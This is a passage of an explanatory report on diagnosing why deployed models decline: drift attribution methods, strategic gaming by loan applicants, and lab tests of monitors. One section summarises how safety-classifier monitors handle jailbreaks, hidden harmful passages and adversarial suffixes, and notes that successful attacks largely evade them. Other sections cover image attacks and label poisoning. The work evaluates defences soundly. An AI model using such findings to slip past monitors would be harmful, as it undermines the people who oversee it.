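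Loans just below and just above $20,000 give a closer comparison. People who request $19,000 and $21,000 should be fairly similar, so a sudden drop in defaults at $20,000 would point more strongly to the missing income check. Even then, applicants choose how much to request, and a self-employed person with a real but irregular income might stay below the limit to avoid difficult paperwork.

The split also depends on the order of calculation. Applying the new default rates to the old mix gives 5.0%, which attributes 1.0 point to the rates and leaves 0.4 for the mix. Cai and colleagues avoid choosing an order by comparing old and new outcomes on a shared mix of cases. Their method, called DISDE, splits the change in average loss into three parts:

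E₁[L₁] − E₀[L₀] = (Eₛ[L₀] − E₀[L₀]) + (Eₛ[L₁] − Eₛ[L₀]) + (E₁[L₁] − Eₛ[L₁])

L₀ and L₁ are the average losses for cases with given inputs in the old and new periods. E₀, E₁ and Eₛ average them over the old, new and shared mixes. The middle part measures the change in P(Y|X), and the outer parts measure the change in P(X). The shared mix weights each kind of case in proportion to *pq*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* and *q* are its shares in the two periods, so it favours cases common to both. With many inputs, the auditor can estimate these weights by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones.

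If each default counts as a loss of 1, the lender's shared mix is 55% small loans. The three parts of the rise are then 0.1, 1.1 and 0.2 points, so the worse small loans still account for most of it.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on a model that predicts employment from US census data. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the fall to a change in P(Y|X) and about 2 to a change in P(X). They had deliberately left out education, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. When they trained a new model with education included, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. An apparent change in the link between inputs and outcomes can therefore come from an input that nobody recorded. For the lender, that input could be actual income, but it could equally be job security.

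DISDE compares only two periods at a time. It needs cases that occur in both, so it cannot assess a group the lender has never served before.

### Sharing a decline among several causes

An auditor with more than two possible causes can use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In the method of Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, the players are the mechanisms that generate the data, such as the spread of ages or the way income depends on age. V(C) is the change in performance if only the mechanisms in set C had changed. With *n* mechanisms, the share of mechanism *d* is:

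share(*d*) = (1/*n*) × Σ [V(C with *d*) − V(C)] / (*n* − 1 choose |C|)

The sum covers every set C that excludes *d*, and |C| is the number of mechanisms in the set. The result is the average effect of adding *d* over all possible orders. In the lender's case there are two orders, so the default rates account for (1.2 + 1.0)/2 = 1.1 points and the mix accounts for (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3.

The calculation assumes that the auditor knows which variables influence which, that the data include all of them, that the mechanisms can change independently, and that the new values also occurred in the old data. Zhang and colleagues show why knowing the causes matters with an example where a model's error rises by the same amount in two situations. In one, the change starts in the input and spreads to the outcome, while in the other it spreads from the outcome to the input. The correct attributions are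 opposite, and an auditor generally cannot determine the direction from observational data.

Overstated income violates the assumption of complete data, because actual income affects repayment but does not appear in the lender's records. The method would attribute the extra defaults to a weaker link between stated income and repayment. That would be a useful clue, but a recession could weaken that link too.

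In their hospital test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on intensive-care patients in the Midwest and applied it to patients in the South. They deliberately removed older patients from the training data. The model's error in predicting deaths, measured by the Brier score, rose by 0.0366 in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to patients' ages, which shows that it could find a known cause. Adding more older patients to the training data improved performance in the South by 10.8%.

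An auditor may want to attribute a change in performance before outcomes arrive. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, match each new case with its most likely earlier version, restore the old values of different inputs, and use Shapley values to estimate how much each input's change affected performance. This method suits a fault such as a dirty camera lens, which changes the image but not the object in front of it. It would mislead the lender in a real downturn, when the matched earlier borrowers no longer indicate who will repay. Decker and colleagues also warn that retraining does not fix a defective sensor, though it may be unavoidable when the link between inputs and outcomes has changed.

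### Finding the affected group and the variable behind it

The lender's auditor already suspected the $20,000 limit and knew where to divide the loans. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) provides tests for an auditor without such a suspicion. Its method, SHIFT, searches for any group in which the model's performance has declined by a large amount, and then for the variables that could explain the decline.

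The auditor first chooses the smallest group worth investigating and the largest decline to tolerate, τ. The starting hypotheses are that no group A of at least that size has declined by more than τ for either reason:

- through a change in its mix of cases: E₁[L₀ | A] − E₀[L₀ | A] ≤ τ
- through a change in outcomes for the same inputs: E₁[L₁ − L₀ | A] ≤ τ

SHIFT uses part of the data to find the group most likely to violate a hypothesis and the rest to test the hypothesis on that group. If it rejects the hypothesis, it tries simpler explanations in which only a few variables have changed. For a change in outcomes, it calculates the loss Lₛ that each simpler explanation predicts and tests whether E₁[L₁ − Lₛ | A] ≤ τ for every group. It keeps an explanation as a candidate unless the test rejects it, so small samples can leave several wrong candidates, and a person has to investigate which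 one is right.

In one test on real data, accuracy fell by 13.7% when a model of public health insurance coverage was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. SHIFT found a group, about half of the Louisiana cases, in which accuracy fell by 19.4%, and identified demographic variables as a possible explanation. Singh and colleagues then updated the model only for that group and those variables. The updated model ranked people slightly better than one retrained for everyone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

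Their other test uncovered a fault. When a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1%. It fell by 15.4% in one group that made up about 42% of the new patients. SHIFT's leading candidate for both kinds of change was the number of emergency visits. The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this figure differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test no longer found a significant decline from a change in the mix of cases.

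Singh and colleagues suggest that a variable implicated in both kinds of change may have changed its meaning. At the lender, stated income could easily be such a variable. Its meaning would change if a new form asked for household instead of personal income, or if applicants began to lie. SHIFT can direct the auditor to the income field, but the auditor then has to read the form and check some payslips to find out which happened.

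### Reading two alarms together

Prinster and colleagues diagnose changes while a model is running by combining two martingale monitors. One watches only the inputs. The other also uses outcomes and adjusts to mild changes in the mix of cases, so it should raise an alarm only when this adjustment fails. Their system, WATCH, interprets the results as follows:

| Input monitor | Outcome monitor | Diagnosis |
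|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Covariate shift mild enough to adjust for |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adjust for |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

Using data from a US survey of medical spending, the researchers simulated each of the three situations 200 times, and the monitors' average behavior matched the predictions in the table. After a harmless change in the mix, a standard monitor raised needless alarms, but the adjusting one did not. After a harmful concept shift, the adjusting monitor took an average of 116 cases to raise an alarm, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test.

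The researchers have since corrected the theory behind WATCH. Earlier versions omitted the condition that each new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The researchers found a counterexample with three observations and added the condition. The correction does not affect the reported experiments, but an auditor should still consider whether the condition is realistic, because order probably matters if one applicant's success encourages friends to apply the following week.

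The two-alarm rule could also misdiagnose fraud by loan applicants. If applicants overstate their incomes, the inputs change and predict repayment less well, so both monitors may raise an alarm. WATCH would classify this as an extreme covariate shift, and the lender might retrain its model on the new applicants when it should be checking their incomes.

### When changing an input pays

*Strategic classification* is the study of decisions about people who may change their inputs in response to the rule. In the original model, from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a decision-maker publishes a rule and applicants then respond. Approval is worth +1 to an applicant and refusal −1, so an applicant facing refusal gains 2 by winning approval. The applicant changes an input only if the burden of doing so is less than 2, and chooses the least burdensome change that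 works. The paper's example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, so parents fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Suppose a loan is worth $1,500 to an applicant, and being caught in a lie would cost them $10,000. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected cost of lying is $500, so lying pays, but at 20% the expected cost rises to $2,000, more than the loan is worth. Many people would not lie in either case, but occasional checks on small loans could deter those who calculate this way.

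The model also predicts that manipulated cases should bunch just inside the limit, because applicants gain nothing by going far past it. Suppose 300 applications a month used to have an estimated risk between 7.5% and 8%, and another 300 between 8% and 8.5%. If the numbers become 420 and 180, the 120 extra cases on the approved side match the 120 missing from the other side. A comparison website that sends suitable applicants would add cases just below 8% without reducing the number just above it, unless it also turned away people who would otherwise have applied. Loan requests may also bunch just below $20,000, but honest applicants who dislike paperwork would produce the same pattern. Applicants who don't know the exact limit will overshoot it, so a lack of bunching does not rule out manipulation.

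Manipulation should also appear mainly in inputs that are easy for applicants to change. An applicant can simply type a higher income but would struggle to remove a debt from a credit bureau's file. If stated incomes rise while bureau records stay the same, the auditor has reason to look further. A real pay rise might eventually show up as larger savings or lower card balances. A broken data feed would instead affect fields from the same supplier, including ones applicants could not alter.

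Working out what a model rewards takes effort, so people who succeed may reuse or sell the method. Applications that share a broker, a device or an employer's telephone number can reveal this. But these links can also have innocent explanations, since families share computers and a broker may work in a poor district.

Timing can also help identify exploitation, which should begin after applicants learn about the rule and may spread as more of them hear of it. Applicants can learn about a rule even if the lender doesn't publish it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models applicants who estimate a secret rule from the data available to them, and Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. If small-loan applications rise a week after an online forum explains how to avoid the income check, the forum is a plausible cause, but so is an advertising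 campaign that started in the same week.

The most informative sign of exploitation is a change in applicants' behaviour when the rule changes. Suppose the lender lowers its income-check limit from $20,000 to $15,000 for a random half of new applicants and tells them before they apply. If their requests begin to bunch just below $15,000 while the other half's remain bunched just below $20,000, the rule is influencing behaviour, since a downturn would affect both halves alike. The experiment cannot show how many of the applicants who lowered their requests were lying, and it needs the policy owner's approval.

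### Comparing brokers who serve different people

A broker whose clients state high incomes may be encouraging them to lie or may just have richer clients. Chang and colleagues study this problem among US health insurers, which receive more public money for members with more diagnoses. In their model, each insurer weighs the extra payment against its reluctance to exaggerate. They prove that an auditor cannot calculate this reluctance from the reported diagnoses without knowing how many members are truly ill.

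Suppose one insurer reports that 10% of its members have a condition when 5% do, and another reports about 14% when 12% do. An auditor who ranked the insurers by their reported rates would investigate the second, even though the first exaggerates more.

The auditor can rank insurers by estimating what each would have reported for the same members. The estimates require data on every characteristic that affects both the choice of insurer and the diagnosis, as well as some similar members at each insurer. In a simulation with 20 insurers that served very different populations, checking the seven highest-ranked found 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a method that looks for outliers. The advantage disappeared when the insurers served similar populations.

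Chang and colleagues also ranked US states by how readily their healthcare providers appeared to exaggerate diabetes diagnoses in Medicare, the public insurance for older people. The ranking correlated modestly with the share of for-profit providers, a suspected cause of exaggeration. But they compared the ranking with 104 state statistics, and the strongest positive correlation had a *p*-value of 0.036. About four of 104 unrelated statistics would reach that level by chance. Differences in the quality of care could also explain why some states diagnose more diabetes.

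The lender's auditor could use the same approach to decide which brokers to examine first. A high rank would justify checking a sample of the broker's applications, but not accusing the broker of fraud.

### Improvement, lawful adaptation and deceit

Some applicants change their inputs by becoming safer borrowers. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) defines improvement as an action that changes both the true attribute and the observed input, and gaming as one that changes only the observed input. Paying off a debt is an improvement if it makes the applicant more likely to repay a new loan. Moving the debt to a relative's card for a month is gaming, because it makes the credit file look better without reducing the household's debt.

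Hardt and colleagues define gaming as gaining an unintended advantage by methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules, as the parents with an attic full of books did. A borrower who requests $19,900 to avoid an income check has adapted lawfully if the stated income is true, but has committed deceit if it is invented. Only the invented income is exploitation, since the policy allows anyone to request a smaller loan. If lawful adaptation causes losses, the lender should change its rule.

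Later outcomes can help distinguish real improvement from cosmetic change. Suppose a group of applicants lowers its estimated default risk from 9% to 7%. About 7% will default if the improvement is real, but the rate will stay near 9% if it is cosmetic. The lender would need roughly 1,100 such borrowers and six months to distinguish the two rates reliably. Even a rate clearly near 9% would not show whether the applicants had adapted lawfully or lied.

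*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) proves that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires solving a difficult causal problem. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) adds that this requires assumptions about what causes what. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) objects that the usual methods rely on expert knowledge, often unavailable, of which inputs people can genuinely improve. Its model allows improvement and manipulation to occur together without sorting the inputs in advance, but an auditor would still need other evidence to judge an individual applicant.

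Changing an input is also harder for some groups than for others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of test preparation, which lets applicants who can afford it inflate their scores. A lender that searches only for crude lies may catch poorer applicants and miss richer ones who paid for advice. Chang and colleagues add that people and firms are not equally able to answer an accusation. They recommend running a detection method alongside existing audits, without acting on its results, before adopting it.

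### Re-verifying a random sample

The lender can measure false statements directly by checking incomes for a random sample of small loans. The sample should include loans from before and after defaults rose, since some people overstated their incomes in the earlier period too.

Suppose staff obtain tax records for 400 small loans from the validation period and 400 from a year later. The number of borrowers who had overstated their income by more than a tenth rose from 16 (4%) to 52 (13%). This nine-point rise has a margin of error of about four points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

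The auditor can then work out how much of the rise in defaults this explains. If borrowers who overstate their income default at 20%, the others must have defaulted at about 4.4% at validation to give an overall rate of 5%. With 13% overstating and everyone else as safe as before, the new rate would be about 6.4%. Overstated incomes would then explain 1.4 points of the two-point rise in small-loan defaults, leaving 0.6 points due to something else, perhaps a weaker economy.

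Borrowers who don't provide records can distort the result, because those who lied about their income have the most to lose by providing them. If 40 of the 400 later borrowers provided no records and 52 of the others had overstated their income, the true share of the 400 who overstated it would be between 13% and 23%. The auditor should report that range.

A false figure may also be an honest mistake. Careless errors should go in both directions, so 13% overstating and 3% understating would suggest more than carelessness. But if the form asks for take-home pay and many people enter their salary before tax, those mistakes will all overstate income, and the lender should correct its form. To establish intent in a particular application, an investigator needs evidence such as a forged payslip or a broker's message telling the applicant what to write.

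### An order for the investigation

Checks for tampering and faults come first because they are quick and can give a definite answer. An undetected fault would also distort every later comparison.

1. Preserve the logs, settings and access records before telling anyone who could alter them.
2. Compare the running system with the approved version and replay its decisions. If a setting has changed, find out who changed it and whether they had approval.
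3. Compare logged inputs with suppliers' files and pipeline records. Correct any fault and recalculate the figures.
4. Split the remaining change into mix and outcomes, then look for the groups and variables behind it.
5. List outside events that could explain the change, such as a downturn or a new sales channel, and look for similar borrowers whom they did not affect.
6. Write down what manipulation should look like in the affected group before searching for it, since almost any large dataset contains some odd pattern.
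7. Re-verify a random sample from both periods, and estimate how much of the change false statements explain.
8. If doubt remains and the policy's owner agrees, change the rule for a random half of new applicants.
9. Pass individual cases to fraud investigators, who can examine documents and hear the applicant's account.

The auditor should keep looking after finding one cause, because there may be several. Someone who raised the lender's threshold might also have worked with a broker who submitted false incomes.

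| Check | Drift | Fault | False inputs | Tampering | Innocent explanation of a suspicious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Decisions match | Mismatches if the fault is in code or settings | Decisions match | Mismatches | Staff approved an update but did not register it |
| Logged inputs against suppliers' files | Match | Differ if a feed is broken | Match, since suppliers don't hold stated incomes | Usually match | The supplier corrected its files later |
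| Start of the change | Gradual, or after an outside event | At a software release or outage | After applicants learn the rule | When someone edits the system | An advertising campaign began in the same week |
| Inputs that change | Related inputs change together | Inputs from one source | Inputs that are cheap to alter | Usually none | Pay has risen, but other records don't yet show it |
| Cases near a limit | Usually no bunching | Bunching if software rounds or fills in values | Too many on one side and too few on the other | Approvals beyond the approved limit | Honest applicants are avoiding paperwork |
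| Brokers and devices | Change spread widely | Change follows one system or channel | Change concentrated among a few | Favoured cases may share a contact | Relatives share a computer |
| Random re-verification | No rise in false statements | Stored values differ from what applicants entered | More false statements than before | No rise in false statements | The form confuses pay before and after tax |
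| Rule change for a random half | Little reaction | Little reaction | Behaviour follows the new rule | Little reaction | Honest applicants also adjust their requests |

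## Laboratory tests of monitors under drift and attack

In a laboratory test, researchers change the data and see whether a monitor raises an alarm. They know when the change began and what caused it, whereas the imaginary lender's auditor has to infer both. They can therefore measure a monitor's detection rate, false alarms and delay, but only for the kinds of change they chose to create.

### A weaker link behind unchanged inputs

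*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* uses a mental health survey of technology workers. The researchers trained a model built from decision trees to predict which respondents had sought treatment. They also fitted equations for how the survey answers depend on one another, and used these to generate artificial respondents. Over 20 steps, they halved the strength of one link, between mental health problems that interfere with work and the decision to seek treatment. This could happen if employees lost faith in professional help and tried to treat themselves.

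The model's precision, the share of people it flagged who had sought treatment, fell from 78% to a low of 64% and ended at 69%. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the three most influential inputs never raised an alarm. Neither did a monitor that checks whether a few summary variables can still reproduce all the inputs. Another monitor compared the largest shift in any of the 22 inputs with a fixed threshold. It raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 points measured, including two before precision had fallen. All 14 were false alarms, because the researchers never changed the distribution of the inputs.

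The monitors were bound to miss this decline, because it was a pure concept shift. The test is more informative about how much change the model could withstand. Precision fell below the researchers' limit of 70% once the link had lost about a third of its strength. In most of the 50 repetitions, this happened when the link had lost between 21% and 44% of its strength. When the researchers weakened the links for four other influential inputs by up to half, precision never stayed below the limit. A lender could run a similar simulation to find the link its model depends on most, then concentrate its checks there.

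Solozobov ran a related test on about 590,000 card transactions from a public fraud dataset, injecting artificial drift and withholding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators that need no outcomes detected every covariate shift and every mixed shift, but missed every concept shift that left the inputs unchanged. An average detection rate would therefore depend entirely on how many shifts of each kind the test included. For example, nine covariate shifts and one such concept shift would give 90%.

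### A local change that the overall figures miss

Sometimes the inputs change, but in too few cases to move the overall figures much. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this with a language model that flags toxic online comments. They trained it on older comments and ran it on 6,500 from 2017. A global monitor compared how often short sequences of characters occurred in the two periods and found a distance of 0.08, far below its alarm threshold of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking people's identity rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the share that were toxic but missed by the model rose by 1.2 points. Both exceeded their thresholds of half a point.

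In a second test, Xin and colleagues trained the model on one set of comments and ran it on another that people had written to be hard for classifiers. The share of missed toxic comments rose by 13 points, and measures of the model's uncertainty and predicted toxicity also raised alarms. The global monitor again raised none, but its distance was 0.28, so it would have raised an alarm with a threshold of 0.25. The researchers set the thresholds by hand, and the comparison between global and specific monitors depends partly on those choices.

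The specific monitors also had labeled comments, which a live system may lack. Without labels, a monitor can't count the toxic comments that were missed. The lender would similarly have to wait six months to count bad loans. Identity attacks are easier to count early, just as the lender could track stated incomes for each broker before any loan defaults.

The tests measured neither the false alarm rate, because they included no period without change, nor the detection delay, because they compared single batches. A threshold of half a percentage point could easily produce false alarms. If 10% of comments attacked someone's identity and nothing changed, the rate in one random sample of 6,500 comments would exceed the rate in another by more than half a point about 17% of the time.

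### Sudden changes in a stream of prompts

Leong reports detection, false alarms and delay together. His monitor watches the scores that safety classifiers give to prompts sent to language models. He tested two small classifiers and two large ones. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five other sources:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- harmful prompts that mix languages
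- harmful passages placed inside long texts
- real "jailbreaks", which try to make a model break its rules
- prompts with added text designed to fool a classifier

The monitor applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to the latest 100 or 200 scores, with the threshold Leong had set on 50 unchanged streams. He counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching unchanged stream raised none. By this standard the monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 tests, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800, so the other 106 failed because of false alarms. With the 100-score window the average delay was 40 prompts, but the averages for particular classifiers and sources ranged from 24 to 94.

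These results overstate the monitor's performance because the change was so large, with most streams going from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The software also cut off long texts after 1,000 characters. For two-thirds of them, the classifier received only the harmless beginning, so the monitor was detecting long texts rather than harmful passages. The false alarm rates of 2.0% to 9.5% are not fully independent of the threshold, because one of the streams used to set it contained the same prompts as every unchanged stream used to test it.

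When Leong mixed a steady share of changed prompts into a simulated stream, the monitor reached 80% detection only if that share was at least 20%, and it then needed about 365 prompts. A method that adds up small deviations over time could detect a share of 4% after about 930 prompts, but its false alarm rate is uncertain. In one run on varied harmless prompts, it raised a false alarm in every stream. In another run of nominally the same experiment, it did so in fewer than 7% of streams. Leong did not resolve the discrepancy and does not claim the method is reliable.

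The monitor did worst on successful attacks. Leong selected 22 prompts that had fooled one of the small classifiers and fed them into its stream. The monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs because most received the same low scores as harmless prompts. Similarly, an applicant who wins approval with a false income gets the same score as a good borrower. Comparing the fooled classifier with one of the large ones worked better. Their disagreement exposed 37 of 49 attacked prompts, while random added text caused similar disagreement in only six of 49. A lender could compare its model with a second one that relies on different inputs, but a false income would probably fool both if both used income.

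Attackers may also target the monitor, and *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) warns that most drift detectors are designed without regard to adversaries.

### Recovering after an alarm

Leong also tested a way to keep the classifiers useful after an alarm. The system gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, and the set should include the true label 90% of the time. This percentage is called *coverage*. After an alarm, the system reweights the old cases to resemble the new ones and recalculates the sets.

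Reweighting usually failed to restore coverage. Coverage fell in 11 of 12 combinations of classifier and source, and reweighting brought only one of the 11 back to 90%. In the worst case, coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it to 19%. One reason is that he found uniform weights for three of the four classifiers. The design also made recovery harder, because all the old cases were harmless and the new ones were labelled harmful, and reweighting harmless examples cannot show how a classifier scores harmful ones.

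Reducing the classifiers' internal data to 32 numbers per prompt raised coverage for jailbreaks from 56% to 89% in one large classifier and from 69% to 90% in the other. Leong did not measure whether this helps with other changes.

Xin and colleagues recovered more by retraining on 800 labelled examples from the new data, most of them chosen because the model was likely to get them wrong. On the comments written to be hard for classifiers, the share of toxic comments caught rose from 71% to 85%, but overall accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. They also conclude that selected examples work better than random ones, but this is harder to judge because their figures for the 2017 comments imply that half the test cases were toxic in one comparison and a third in the other.

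The lender needs new labels to repair its model, either verified incomes or six-month outcomes, so the repair may take longer than a day even if the alarm arrives within one. In the meantime, the lender could verify more incomes or send more applications to a person.

### Attacked images and a mild natural shift

*USAD* comes closest to testing whether a monitor can tell an attack from a natural change. Its experiment used an image classifier trained on small photographs in ten classes. The natural shift was a different set of unaltered photographs of the same classes. The attack altered the original photographs to make the classifier fail, changing each colour value by at most 4 levels on a scale of 255.

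The monitor compared batches of 50 images with 100 reference images. It raised an alarm when the difference was larger than 95% of the differences obtained by shuffling the two groups together. One component measures how strongly the classifier's internal responses vary when the researchers add random noise to an image. This component flagged every attacked batch and wrongly flagged 7.77% of the naturally shifted ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a random attacked batch scores higher than a random naturally shifted one, was 0.9996. A second component measures how widely the internal responses are spread across a batch. It also flagged every attacked batch, wrongly flagged 9.75% of the naturally shifted ones, and had an AUROC of 1.0000.

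However, the alarm rule allows alarms about 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and the natural shift raised the alarm rate by only three to five percentage points. The near-perfect scores therefore compare an attack on every image with a shift that the monitor barely detected. They are weak evidence about a natural shift as large as the attack, which might trigger the same alarm.

The researchers also tried stricter thresholds that allowed false alarms on only 1% of naturally shifted batches, and the two components still caught 99.57% and 99.93% of attacked batches. But they chose these thresholds using the same naturally shifted batches on which they measured the false alarms, whereas operators of a deployed monitor must set its threshold before the next shift arrives.

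Detection also falls quickly when few images are attacked. In a further test, the researchers used a stronger attack on part of each batch and combined the two components.

| Share of images attacked | Detection with 50 images | Detection with 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 11% |

The 5% in the bottom row is no better than the false alarm rate. According to the researchers' theory, if the attacked share halves, the monitor needs roughly four times as much data to keep the same detection rate. Larger batches of new images eventually stop helping unless the reference set also grows. If 13% of the lender's small loans involve overstated incomes, and small loans are 60% of the total, about 8% of all loans are affected. At shares this small, even this monitor was often unreliable on the images it was designed for.

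### Why image attacks may say little about loan applications

Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values, and an attacker can alter all of them slightly without anyone noticing, because the picture still looks the same to a person. A loan application might have 20 fields. The applicant can change only some of them, but can change one by a lot, such as by stating a false income, which goes unnoticed because it is plausible and nobody asks for a payslip.

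False applications also differ from attacked images in the traces they leave. Attacked images tend to produce unusual responses inside the classifier, which the monitor checks for. An application with a false income of $60,000 may be identical to an honest one, because that income is common. Some of the monitor's calculations can't be applied to applications. One adds a little random noise to the input, which is possible with a photograph but not with a category such as "tenant". Others measure the classifier's internal layers, which a simple scorecard doesn't have.

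*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) applied image-style attacks to data on peer-to-peer loans, in which individuals lend to each other through a platform. The paper calls these attacks "stylised approximations", which do not fully reflect what borrowers can feasibly change, what they stand to gain or what a lender verifies. It tests how well credit models withstand the attacks, but not whether a monitor would detect them, and leaves drift to future research.

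### Attack against drift on tabular data

Few experiments test both attack and drift on credit or fraud data. Solozobov added only drift to fraud data, and the peer-to-peer study tested only attacks. The closest substitute uses network traffic from internet-connected devices, which is tabular, like credit and fraud data. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, trained five kinds of model that update themselves as new cases arrive. They then corrupted from 0% to 100% of the training cases with either false labels or random noise. A detector called EDDM raised an alarm when the pattern of the model's errors changed.

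EDDM's alarms gave almost no indication of the attack. For one decision-tree model, EDDM raised 13 alarms with no corruption and 10 when every label was false, although the model's accuracy had dropped from 94% to 6%. Even the 94% shows little skill, because a model would score the same by assigning every case to the larger class. For another model, with noise in 40% of training cases, only one of EDDM's 24 alarms coincided with a corrupted case.

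That last figure is hard to interpret. If the alarms had been spread randomly over the training cases, about ten of the 24 would have coincided with corrupted cases. When every label was false, every alarm during training should have coincided with a corrupted case, but none did. The alarms and the corrupted cases probably came from different parts of the data. Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that an alarm is not proof of an attack. The alarms on clean data are better evidence for this than the overlap is.

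The choice of detector may explain some of the false alarms. *What Changed?* (2026) tested several common detectors on artificial data and found that EDDM raised false alarms on unchanged data at every setting tried. Another detector stopped doing so only at a threshold that made it miss every drift in one type of stream. A third missed 60% of the drifts in that type of stream, and its detection delays ranged from 56 to 5,320 cases. Detectors calibrated to avoid false alarms on stable data still raised an alarm when only the mix of cases changed, which would have led to needless retraining. The paper's own monitor made no mistakes in ten runs of each stream, but ten runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%.

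None of these tests measures how well a monitor can distinguish an attack from a simultaneous drift. The comments in the second test by Xin and colleagues came from a new source and were also written to be difficult, but the design cannot separate the two effects. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that an attack can occur during a genuine drift, and that even a small attack then slows the model's adaptation. The imaginary lender could face both at once in a downturn.

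### Comparing the designs

| Test | Detection | False alarms | Delay | How researchers set thresholds | Attack and drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* | No reliable alarm | One monitor at 14 of 21 points | No detection to time | Fixed values and reference data | Drift only |
| Xin and colleagues | Specific monitors in both tests, global in neither | Not measured | Not measured | By hand | Mixed in the second test |
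| Leong | 86.8% | 2.0% to 9.5% | About 40 prompts | On unchanged streams that overlap with the test | Tested separately |
| *USAD*, main comparison | 100% | 7.77% and 9.75% under a mild shift | One batch of 50 | By shuffling; stricter ones on the test batches | Tested separately |
| Nwokoye and colleagues | Alarms did not track the attack | 13 in one run on clean data | Not measured | Standard detector | Attack only |

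The shift between the older and newer comments used by Xin and colleagues is the most realistic change in the table because real users produced it, but for the same reason nobody knows exactly what caused it. In the mental-health simulation, the cause can be traced to a single equation, but the respondents are artificial. A researcher can have both real data and a known cause by planting a change in the data, as Solozobov did, but that change may still be unlike anything a fraudster would do.

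The choice of threshold matters as much as the realism of the test. Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the test data can usually find one that looks good. To predict performance in deployment, they would need to set the threshold first, then test the monitor on later data from the same system. For the varied prompts that had made false alarms 5.4 times as common, Leong found that recalibrating the threshold on similar prompts cut the false-alarm rate from 23.4% to 2.6%.

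### What a laboratory detection rate can promise

A detection rate of 100% means only that the monitor caught all changes of the tested kind and size, in the tested share of cases. The chance that an alarm means an attack is a different figure, because it also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a monitor catches every attacked batch and wrongly flags 7.77% of the others, as one component did with the photographs. If one batch in 100 is attacked, the monitor raises about eight false alarms for every true one.

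A monitor's failure in a laboratory test predicts its performance in deployment better than a success does. If it misses a large, sudden change that researchers planted in clean data, it will probably miss a smaller one in live data, which also shifts with paydays and advertising campaigns.

A lender can get a more relevant detection rate by planting changes in copies of its own records. Staff could take applications from several stable months and raise the stated income by a third in 2%, 5% or 10% of those for small loans. They would then rerun the model and monitor with thresholds fixed in advance. The unaltered months would give the false alarm rate. Staff should repeat the test on a period when pay rose generally, with and without the planted changes, to see whether the monitor can distinguish inflated incomes from real raises.

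If the monitor caught the planted lies in all of 20 independent tests, the lender could be 95% confident of a true detection rate of at least 86% for lies of that size and frequency. The figure would not apply to a broker who inflates incomes by only a tenth, or one who invents employers instead.

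## Studies of live systems and reviews of firms

When staff test a model by raising the stated incomes in copies of old applications, they have to guess what dishonest applicants would do. In a live system, the auditor can observe what applicants actually do, but then has to find out why the figures changed.

### Models followed over time

The coronavirus pandemic caused a concept shift in lending with a known date. Unemployment rose steeply in spring 2020, and models built on earlier recessions predicted many defaults, but in the US, government payments and payment holidays kept defaults low. The CARES Act, a relief law of March 2020, also required lenders that granted a payment holiday to keep reporting an account as up to date if it had been up to date before, so a borrower with a clean credit record could have stopped paying. Analysts could trace these effects because the law and the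 government payments were public.

Slower changes are unannounced, and an alarm such as Xu's for the ageing mortgage model gives a date without identifying the cause. Singh and colleagues had to compare how the two hospitals extracted their data to explain part of their readmission model's decline.

If a firm retrains its deployed model every quarter, an outsider sees only the deterioration that retraining failed to repair. A model may also change the outcomes it predicts. If a hospital model's warning leads nurses to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. The model therefore appears less accurate when staff respond more effectively.

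Gaming is easier to identify when researchers know what people had just learned or been asked. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites two such cases from public programmes. In Colombia, after local officials learned the eligibility formula, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. In Indonesia, a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to seem poorer.

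### Paying people to game a rule in Kenya

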